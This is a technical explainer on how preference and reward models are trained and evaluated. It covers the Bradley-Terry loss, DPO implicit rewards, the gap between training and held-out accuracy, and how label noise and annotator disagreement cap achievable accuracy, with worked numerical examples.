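# Why preference models rank training pairs better than held-out pairs: hard tasks, underfitting and overfitting

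## How preference models and implicit rewards are trained and scored

A preference model predicts which of two responses to a prompt a judge will prefer. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check. Developers train the model on preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a response labeled "chosen" and a response labeled "rejected". They then use the model to score responses that no judge has compared. How well this works depends on the model's accuracy outside its training data, and preference models often rank their training pairs far more accurately than new ones.

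Suppose a prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response says three or four days and adds that the rice should be refrigerated soon after cooking. The other says two weeks. An annotator marks the first as chosen. The model must learn to score the first response above the second, but the label records only the choice, without a reason. The first response is more accurate, but it is also longer and more cautious, so a model that scored every response by its length would get this pair right. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a similar medical example in which the label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, and many different scoring rules fit it equally well.

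### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn such labels into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons such as matches between players. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

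The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. A raw reward of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training gives no basis for comparing rewards across prompts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the loss that follows from this model by maximum likelihood. For a training set $D$ of prompts with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it is

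$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences, with the pair's reward margin inside the sigmoid. The loss on a pair is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at −2. It never reaches zero, so further training can keep widening the margins of pairs the model already ranks correctly. Most of each update still comes from the pairs it ranks incorrectly, some of which will have bad labels. The gradient weights each pair by one minus the predicted probability of its label, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2.

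Bradley-Terry scores are harder to estimate for responses than for players, because each response is compared far less often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. One such arena had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model played more than 26,000 matches on average, which is ample for estimating one score per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses give only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The score therefore has to be a function of text features, shared across all responses, and this function may or may not generalize to new pairs.

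Sun and colleagues also state assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, some labels will go against the response with the higher true utility, even when every annotator is perfectly consistent.

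### Explicit and implicit rewards

The loss leaves open how to compute $r$. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and response with a language model, takes the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ (the vector of numbers that the network produces for the text), and multiplies it by a learned vector $u$, the linear head:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Training adjusts both the head and the network beneath it. An implicit reward model has no head. Its reward comes from the probabilities that a language model $\pi_\theta$ assigns to the response, set against those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before tuning:

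$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response's implicit reward is positive if tuning has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes), so the implicit reward is a sum of one contribution per token.

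The second formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They started from the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best policy under that objective has a known form, $\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ gives the log-ratio above plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore use the log-ratio as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and tune the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

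Both kinds of model can thus start from the same language model and minimise the same loss on the same pairs. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with six language models of one to eight billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses to chat and instruction prompts with labels from GPT-4. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) matched the training less closely. They used the same pairs for both kinds, but trained explicit models for one epoch (one pass through the data) and DPO models for two, at a fifth of the learning rate. Both groups found that implicit rewards rank at least some kinds of unseen pair less accurately than explicit reward models do, though the different training schedules may have contributed to the gap in the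 2024 comparison.

### What the scores are for

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter data and to label new pairs for another round of training.

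Implicit rewards can also be used to label new preference pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses per prompt from a DPO-tuned model, marked the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again on these pairs. Without a correction for length, the implicit reward's bias toward longer responses carried over into the new dataset, where the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

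Accuracy measures only the order of the scores. That order is all that matters for picking the best sample or labelling a pair, which is why Sun and colleagues treat a consistent ordering as the proper aim of reward modelling. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the reward, because it weighs the reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

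Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer. At the start of DPO, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair is a tie. Reward accuracy under this convention is then exactly 50%.

A tuned language model can also be scored by its ranking accuracy, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This measure does not adjust for the reference model's probabilities. At the start of DPO, it equals the reference model's ranking accuracy.

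The two measures can give different results for the same pair. Suppose the responses about cooked rice have the following (invented) natural log-probabilities, and let $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −48 | −40 |
| Log-probability, tuned model | −45 | −42 |
| Change through tuning | +3 | −2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.3 | −0.2 |

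The reward margin is 0.5, the predicted probability of the label is 0.62, and the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the preferred response's log-probability (−45) is still below the rejected response's (−42). Tuning has cut the odds in favour of the rejected response from about 3,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so the model is still far more likely to generate that response. If the annotator had preferred the other response, both accuracy results would be reversed.

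The two verdicts differ because of how the reference model ranked the pair before tuning. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the tuned model also ranks it correctly. The loss in the example is 0.47, but the result doesn't apply because the reference model ranked the pair incorrectly.

Such disagreement is common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO the chosen response had the higher likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token. This length normalisation avoids penalising long responses, whose total probability shrinks with every added token. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an openly available DPO-tuned model, Chen and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of 42% on one validation set without length normalisation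 and 54% with it. A low ranking accuracy is therefore not evidence that the implicit reward has failed to fit its training pairs, and neither measure should be used in place of the other.

### Training, held-out and shifted test sets

Training accuracy measures how well a model fits the labels it was trained on. Held-out accuracy is measured on pairs from the same source that researchers set aside before training, so the prompts, response writers and judges are of the same kind and only the individual pairs are new. A shifted test set differs from the training set in more than the individual pairs.

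Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift between training and test data. In a prompt shift, the prompts change. They tested this by training on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and evaluating on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same annotators. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source. For this test, they kept the UltraFeedback validation prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them using the original protocol. Razin and colleagues instead distinguish token-level shifts, which paraphrase or translate the UltraFeedback responses without changing their meaning, from domain shifts, which replace chat with mathematics or code.

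The standard of judgement can also change. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, holds the correctness of responses fixed and varies their style. The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of its pairs correctly. Whether a test set counts as shifted also depends on the model's training data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), four reward heads were each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, then tested on a common set drawn from UltraFeedback and relabelled by an existing reward model. That set is close to a held-out set for the head trained on UltraFeedback and clearly shifted for the other three.

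Scores from different benchmarks may not share a chance level, and subtracting a score in one format from a score in another would produce a meaningless gap. Guessing gets 50% on pairs but 25% in most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where one correct response appears with three wrong ones. A model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 80% of the time could score anywhere from 40% to 80% in this four-response format, depending on whether its errors fall on the same prompts. On *RMGAP*, the best result drops from 69.97% on pairs to 49.27% when the model must pick one response out of several.

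### Three meanings of "generalisation gap"

The literature uses "generalisation gap" for at least three quantities. In classical learning theory, it is the difference between a model's error on its training sample and its expected error on the distribution the sample came from. Razin and colleagues use it for the difference in accuracy between explicit and implicit reward models on unseen pairs. Zhao defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the distribution that supplied the comparisons and how well it predicts them on the outputs of the policy, the language model tuned against it.

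From here on, the generalisation gap is a model's training accuracy minus its held-out accuracy. The explicit-implicit difference is the held-out accuracy of an explicit reward model minus that of an implicit one trained on the same pairs.

These measures can differ widely within one experiment. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to tell whether a list of vertices forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to its start. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On held-out pairs, the explicit model scored 98.0% and the implicit model 99.3%. The generalisation gaps are therefore 2.0 and 0.7 percentage points, and the explicit-implicit difference is −1.3 points, negative because the implicit model scored higher. Zhao's quantity cannot be computed from these figures because it requires preference labels on text written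 by the tuned policy.

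## What a gap between training and held-out accuracy can and cannot show

### Three parts of the held-out error

A preference model that ranks 70% of its held-out pairs correctly is 30 points short of a perfect score, but some of those points may be out of reach for any model. Annotators sometimes mark the worse response as chosen, and a model that always picked the better one would disagree with them on those pairs. The label ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach in expectation against such labels. Let $C$ be the ceiling, $H$ the held-out accuracy, and $M$ the best accuracy that the same kind of model, trained by the same method, could reach with unlimited data. The shortfall from 100% then splits into three parts:

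$$1 - H = (1 - C) + (C - M) + (M - H)$$

If a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, label noise caps accuracy at 75%, and unlimited data would bring the model to 73%, then 25 of the 30 missing points are due to label noise, 2 to the limits of the model and its training, and 3 to limited data.

Learning theory divides error in a similar way. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve, and adds three errors. Approximation error is the loss added by restricting the search to one class of networks. Statistical error comes from training on a finite sample. Optimisation error is the difference between the training loss the algorithm reached and the lowest one the class allows. Bottou and Bousquet (2007) had already argued in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that optimisation error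 changes the usual tradeoffs when the learning problem is large.

The Bayes risk corresponds to $1-C$, approximation error to $C-M$ and statistical error to $M-H$. Optimisation error counts towards $C-M$ if it would persist with unlimited data, as error from a badly chosen learning rate would. The match is loose because the theory concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Preference models minimise a logistic loss, and the model with the lowest loss in its class may not have the highest accuracy.

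The split matters because different changes reduce different parts of the error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class of models reduces approximation error but can increase the error from limited data. More training data reduces the error from limited data. Neither change removes label noise in the test set. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with emotion labels, is irreducible, so the raw error overstates how much a model could improve.

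Training accuracy, $T$, doesn't appear in the split at all. The generalisation gap, $T-H$, can equal one of the three parts only by coincidence. Its relation to them is easier to see with both accuracies measured from the ceiling:

$$T - H = (T - C) + (C - H)$$

Here $C-H$ is how much held-out accuracy can still improve, and $T-C$ is how far training accuracy exceeds the ceiling. With a 30-point gap, the possible improvement may therefore be 30 points, 5 points or almost zero.

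### Accuracy under random label flips

Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the pair and of the model's prediction, and that the model picks the truly better response with probability $a$. The model and the label agree if both are right, which has probability $a(1-e)$. They also agree if both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$, because a pair has only one wrong answer. The observed accuracy is the sum:

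$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With $e = 0.25$ and $a = 0.90$ this gives $0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$. A perfect model would score 75%. At this flip rate, each point of true accuracy adds only half a point to the observed score, so a model that is wrong on 10% of pairs scores 5 points below a perfect one. This rate is plausible for real data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite estimates of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human comparisons.

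Noisy test labels still rank models correctly under these assumptions, since the observed score rises with $a$ whenever $e$ is below one half. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of classes. The highest expected accuracy on noisy labels is $1-e$, and the classifier that reaches it gets every true label right. The paper also shows that a modest noisy validation set is enough to estimate accuracy on noisy labels. With 1,000 examples, there is a 99% probability that accuracy on the noisy distribution is at most 4.8 points below the measured accuracy.

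Recovering $a$ from the observed score is harder, because dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies the sampling error. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives how many noisy test examples are needed to replace one perfectly labelled example, assuming a known flip rate and independent errors. For the model above, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives about nine noisy examples for each perfectly labelled one.

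The assumption most likely to fail is that the model's errors are independent of the label errors. If annotators and the model both favour long answers, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that the model is wrong on 10% of pairs and the labels are wrong on 25%. If the two never err on the same pair, the observed accuracy is 65%. If all of the model's errors fall on pairs with wrong labels, it is 85%. The second score can exceed 75% because label errors that a model can predict are not random noise, and the ceiling for such labels is higher than $1-e$.

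### Three models at the same flip rate

The table compares three invented models, all trained and tested on labels with a flip rate of 25%. The formula gives each model's accuracy on new pairs against the true preferences.

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Generalisation gap | True accuracy on new pairs | Held-out points still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ceiling | 75% | 75% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
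| Underfitted | 62% | 61% | 1 | 72% | 14 |
| Noise memorised | 100% | 70% | 30 | 90% | 5 |

The model with the largest gap is much better than the underfitted model, whose gap is almost zero. The better model has a 30-point gap, and 25 of those points come from reproducing wrong training labels that no general rule could predict. It therefore agrees with the true preference on only 75% of its training pairs, compared with 90% of new pairs.

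Label noise alone doesn't create a gap, because it lowers training and held-out accuracy alike for a model that has learned only the true preferences. Im and Li prove that a model can learn those preferences from noisy labels under favourable conditions. For DPO and related losses, error on clean pairs stays close to zero even when almost half the labels are flipped, provided that the two kinds of example are well separated in the model's representation and the training set is large enough. Their proof covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it doesn't apply to a model that has gone on to memorise its data.

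In experiments, wrong training labels reduce accuracy moderately. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their evaluation accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but few crossed it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones, which makes about a quarter of all labels wrong, reduced average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

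Underfitting alone doesn't produce a large gap either, because a model that hasn't learned a pattern does worse on the pairs that depend on it in both sets. The underfitted model in the table is 13 points below the ceiling on training pairs and 14 points below it on held-out pairs.

Training accuracy above the ceiling, by contrast, is a sign of memorisation. The relevant ceiling is the one for the training labels, which may be cleaner or noisier than the test labels. The share of wrong labels in a training set varies by chance, but in 10,000 pairs with a flip rate of 25% its standard deviation is only 0.4 percentage points, so chance would not plausibly explain a training accuracy of even 80%. Training accuracy at or below the ceiling doesn't rule out memorisation. A model that memorised half of its training pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75% in training, which is the ceiling,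 and 50% on held-out pairs.

Chen, Ye and colleagues give an example of the effect of more data, again with a flip rate of 25%. Their task has eight possible inputs, four in each of two classes. When the sample contains each input once, a classifier can fit all the labels, but it then gets only 75% of the true classes right. In a sample of 32, each input appears several times with conflicting labels. A classifier can fit at most 75% of these labels, which it does by predicting the majority label for each input, and it then gets every true class right. With more data, training accuracy thus falls from 100% to 75% while true accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. Preference datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, so a reward model can only average out the noise through features that different pairs share.

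Memorised noise can also do more harm than it does in the table. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that a network with enough capacity to fit every label will get new examples wrong as often as its training labels are wrong. Putting $a = 1-e$ into the formula gives a held-out accuracy of $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ for two classes, or 62.5% at this flip rate, which is within two points of the underfitted model's. Held-out accuracy alone could hardly separate the two models, but training accuracy would be 100% for the network that fits every label and 62% for the underfitted one.

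### Three meanings of a hard task

People may call a preference task hard because its labels are close to coin flips. For example, two answers about how long cooked rice keeps may both say three or four days, one in a sentence and one in a list, and annotators will split evenly between them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated such pairs by drawing the probability of preferring one response uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. The best possible predictor would agree with 55% of these labels on average. As the share of these pairs in the data rose from 10% to 80%, the reward models made worse choices on a test set without such pairs, and their results varied more from run to run.

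In other pairs, one answer is definitely better, but it is hard to tell which. Both rice answers might give the right number of days, while one adds that the rice can safely stand on the counter overnight first. A careful annotator will always reject that one. The highest achievable accuracy on such pairs is near 100%, so a low score means the model has more to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle task of Razin and colleagues is an extreme case, because a program can check every label.

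A pair may also be hard only for a particular model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats a pair as hard when the implicit rewards of its two responses are close. The rewards depend on the model that supplies them, and they can be close either because the responses are equally good or because the model failed to recognize that one is better. Shen and colleagues found that the benefit of training on certain pairs also depended on the model. Pairs whose responses had dissimilar text embeddings often helped a 350-million-parameter model more than a random sample of the same size, but they made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

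Whether a model should memorise a difficult pair depends on why the pair is difficult. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) proposes that an ideal reward model would learn general rules and memorise the difficult, low-margin pairs, including both subtle comparisons and controversial topics. Memorising is reasonable for subtle comparisons, since the label is right and may help with similar cases. On a controversial topic, the label records one user's opinion, and a model that memorises it will do no better with a user who holds the opposite view.

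Real datasets mix all of these pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so one flip rate for a whole dataset is a simplification. Suppose half the pairs have correct labels and the other half are labeled by coin flip. The average flip rate is still 25% and the ceiling is still 75%. But a model that is wrong on 10% of all pairs scores 75% if its errors all fall on the coin-flip pairs, and 65% if they all fall on the correctly labeled pairs.

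### From a large gap to a verdict of overfitting

High training accuracy and low held-out accuracy do not by themselves show that a model has overfitted. That inference is common, but it depends on several other premises.

Training accuracy above the ceiling set by label noise probably comes from fitting individual pairs, but if the training labels are nearly free of noise, a model can reach 95% by learning real regularities. It can also reach 95% by learning superficial ones. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the training loss of a reward model trained on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to almost zero while the model learned surface patterns in the data. Such a shortcut needn't produce a gap, because it may work equally well on held-out pairs from the same source. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, Verhoeven and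 colleagues found that reward models relied on the style of the model that wrote each response. They warn that such shortcuts can inflate evaluation scores. Zhao adds that a model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters.

Whether a held-out accuracy of 70% is low depends on the highest accuracy the task allows. The model could gain only 5 points if that ceiling is 75%, but 25 points if it is 95%. Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by having the same pairs annotated more than once.

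The inference is also valid only if the two sets are comparable. Suppose a developer removes doubtful labels from the training set but not from the test set, so that 5% of training labels and 25% of test labels are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on both sets would score 90.5% in training and 72.5% on the test, a gap of 18 points without any memorisation. A shift in prompts or responses between the sets can also produce a gap in a model that has fitted its training distribution well.

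Finally, a gap doesn't show overfitting, which means that fitting the training pairs more closely has made the model worse on new ones. Showing that requires a comparison with an earlier checkpoint or a more restrained training run. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and on Community, another dataset of human preferences. Held-out accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% and 72%. After three epochs, when the models had memorised most training pairs, it was only two or three points lower, at 63% and 69%. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business use, describes a much worse outcome. The performance of the reward models collapsed on a second epoch over the same data, and the developers limited each stage of training to data the model had not yet seen. In both cases the evidence of harm is the fall in performance between epochs, which the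 developers could have detected without measuring training accuracy.

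## Label noise and disagreement as a limit on accuracy

### The ceiling under the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each pair has its own flip rate. If the true rewards of two responses differ by $\Delta$, an annotator picks the one with the higher reward with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$. A model can do no better than to pick that response every time, and it then agrees with the label with the same probability. The label ceiling is the average over all pairs:

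$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(|\Delta|)\big]$$

Suppose the difference is 1 for every pair. The ceiling is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73.1%, and even a model that knew the true rewards would disagree with 26.9% of the labels. The loss has a limit too. It is lowest when the model's reward margin equals the true difference, and its expected value is then

$$-0.731 \ln 0.731 - 0.269 \ln 0.269 \approx 0.582 \text{ nats}$$

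If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward margin on every pair is 1, a model that knows the rewards exactly scores 73.1%, with an expected loss of 0.582 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 nats, so perfect knowledge of the rewards lowers the loss by only 0.11. If the average training loss on many such pairs falls well below 0.582, the model is fitting individual labels. Overconfidence raises the loss on new pairs. A model that gave every pair a margin of 3 instead of 1 would still score 73.1%, but its expected loss would be 0.855, worse than guessing. Held-out loss can therefore rise while held-out accuracy stays at the ceiling.

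The accuracy ceiling depends on how the reward differences are distributed, not just on their average. If half the pairs have a difference of 0 and the other half a difference of 2, the average is still 1, but the ceiling drops to 69.0%. The lowest attainable loss also drops, to 0.529 nats, so a dataset with a lower attainable loss can also have a lower accuracy ceiling.

How a developer collects responses affects how much the two responses in a pair differ. Shen and colleagues compared the text embeddings of the responses in each pair and found many more pairs with similar responses in HH-RLHF, where both responses come from language models of the same family, than in UltraFeedback. This is a reason to expect a lower maximum accuracy on HH-RLHF, although responses with similar wording can still differ in quality.

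### Estimating the ceiling from several annotators

Nobody knows the true rewards, but several labels per pair give some information about them. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would prefer the first response. The best guess at a random annotator's label is correct with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, and the ceiling on accuracy is the average of this probability over all pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, which gives the formula above.

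With only a few votes per pair, the majority's share of the votes overstates $\max(p, 1-p)$, because some votes agree by chance. If annotators voted by flipping coins, the majority would still hold 75% of the votes on average with three annotators and 69% with five.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, collected votes of this kind for graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of the pairs, four of the five agreed on 36.1%, and the other 46.6% split three to two. Zhu and colleagues use the majority's average share of the votes, 0.741, as the ceiling on accuracy. They also calculate a second ceiling of 0.767, which assumes that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs. They warn that an accuracy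 above 0.78 very likely means that test data leaked into training or that the labels are misaligned. The small model they trained on the dataset reached 0.611.

Zhu and colleagues describe 0.741 as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but their calculation includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, a designer on the larger side of a 3–2 split faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and one on the smaller side faces a 3–1 majority for the other image. Excluding the designer's own vote and giving half credit for ties lowers the score over all pairs to 0.60. Under the original calculation, five designers flipping coins would have scored 0.69.

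*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* avoids this problem by splitting each text's annotators into two groups. One group's votes provide the ceiling and a prediction, and the other group's votes score the prediction, so chance agreement within the first group does not raise the score. On coin flips, this method correctly gives 50%. On the vote splits in TASTE, predicting from three designers and scoring against the other two gives 60%. This is probably too low as a ceiling, because a majority of three sometimes favours the less popular image.

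The conclusion can depend on the choice of estimator. On GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per text, the emotion study's estimates of the irreducible share of a classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. The paper treats a classifier score clearly above the estimated ceiling as a warning that the estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked, or the score and the ceiling may refer to different kinds of label.

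### Why agreement between two people is not the ceiling

The highest accuracy a model could reach is usually higher than the agreement rate between two annotators, though people often treat them as the same. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer one response, two random annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never more than $\max(p, 1-p)$, the probability that a model that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random annotator. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, two of them agree 68% of the time, while the model agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. For a Bradley-Terry score difference of 1, the two figures are 60.7% and 73.1%.

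A model that has learned which response most people prefer can predict other people's labels better than a single annotator can, because the annotator sometimes prefers the other response. The model has no such advantage on pairs where everyone agrees or where opinion is evenly split.

An average agreement rate $A$ between random annotators does set bounds on the ceiling for predicting one annotator's label:

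$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2A-1}$$

Two designers in TASTE agree on 57.6% of pairs, so the accuracy ceiling for predicting one designer's choice lies between 57.6% and 69.5%. The ceiling would be 57.6% if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, and 69.5% if the majority were equally large on every pair. The observed vote splits are close to those expected in the second case.

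The ceiling is higher when the target is a majority vote, because a panel's majority is more predictable than any one of its members. If 69.5% of designers favoured one image in every pair, a model that always picked that image would match the majority of a five-designer panel on about 83% of pairs. An accuracy above 0.78 is therefore a good reason to look for leakage, but it doesn't prove there is a problem.

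### Published noise rates

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers estimate their noise rates from agreement studies on a sample or with models. Shen and colleagues cite 76% agreement between humans and the labels of a summarisation dataset, and 73% between annotators of responses to general instructions. For HH-RLHF, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites about 63% agreement between crowd workers and researchers at Anthropic, which collected the dataset. If both parties err independently and with the same probability on every pair, these rates imply that about 14%, 16% and 25% of labels are wrong, respectively.

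*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) says that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may have corrupted labels, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate above 20% for many datasets. Both papers cite earlier work for these figures, so neither figure is a new measurement.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports new estimates. The last column of the table shows the highest expected accuracy if these estimates were rates of independent label flips.

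| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% | 98.6% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | 96.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% | 93.9% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% | 61.0% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | People | 47.77% | 52.2% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags items whose label conflicts with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, or 38.97%. The paper reports no human check of whether the flagged labels were wrong.

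The study also models single responses, each with its own label, rather than pairs. In HH-RLHF, "chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative. A poor answer about storing rice can be chosen because the other answer was worse, and a classifier given only that answer may well predict that it was rejected. Cleanlab would then flag a correct label. This problem doesn't arise in the three datasets with low estimates, because there the study uses ratings of single responses for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. The difference between 6% and 39% may therefore reflect the form of the labels as much as their quality.

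### Testing the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

If 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF were independent flips, no model could be expected to score above 61.0% on held-out pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model with about three billion parameters on the dataset, and it scored 68.05%. Their own method, in which two reward models select training pairs for each other, reached 72.39%. If more than 27.6% of the labels were independent flips, the highest expected accuracy would be below that score. The method keeps whichever of its two models scores better on a held-out set, which may raise the result slightly but is very unlikely to explain the 11-point gap above 61.0%.

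A separate experiment in the same paper also counts against the estimate. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels at random, and the standard model still scored 59.99% on the unaltered test labels. If 39% of the labels had been wrong to begin with, about 48% of the training labels would have been wrong after the flips, making them nearly random. A perfect model would then have scored only 61.0% on the test labels, so a score of 59.99% would mean that the model picked the truly better response in 95% of the test pairs. Nearly random labels are unlikely to have produced a model that accurate.

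An error rate near 25% fits the evidence better. It is consistent with the 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers if both groups err equally often, and it puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 75%, just above the best score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. If the researchers made no errors, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37% and the ceiling 63%, which the reported accuracies also exceed.

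These tests rule out a high rate of independent flips only, since errors that a model can learn to predict don't lower the ceiling.

Label noise explains much less of the error on UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues' standard model scored 72.60%, and the best method they compared scored 73.65%. If the 6% noise estimate is roughly right, label noise limits accuracy to about 94%, so some 20 points of error must have other causes.

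### What happens when researchers flip labels

When Shen and colleagues (2024) flipped 30% of the training labels, most of their reward models lost little accuracy. The one built on Llama2-7B lost the most, keeping 78.9% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF. With a loss of that size, a model that scored 70% before the flips would score about 55% after them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

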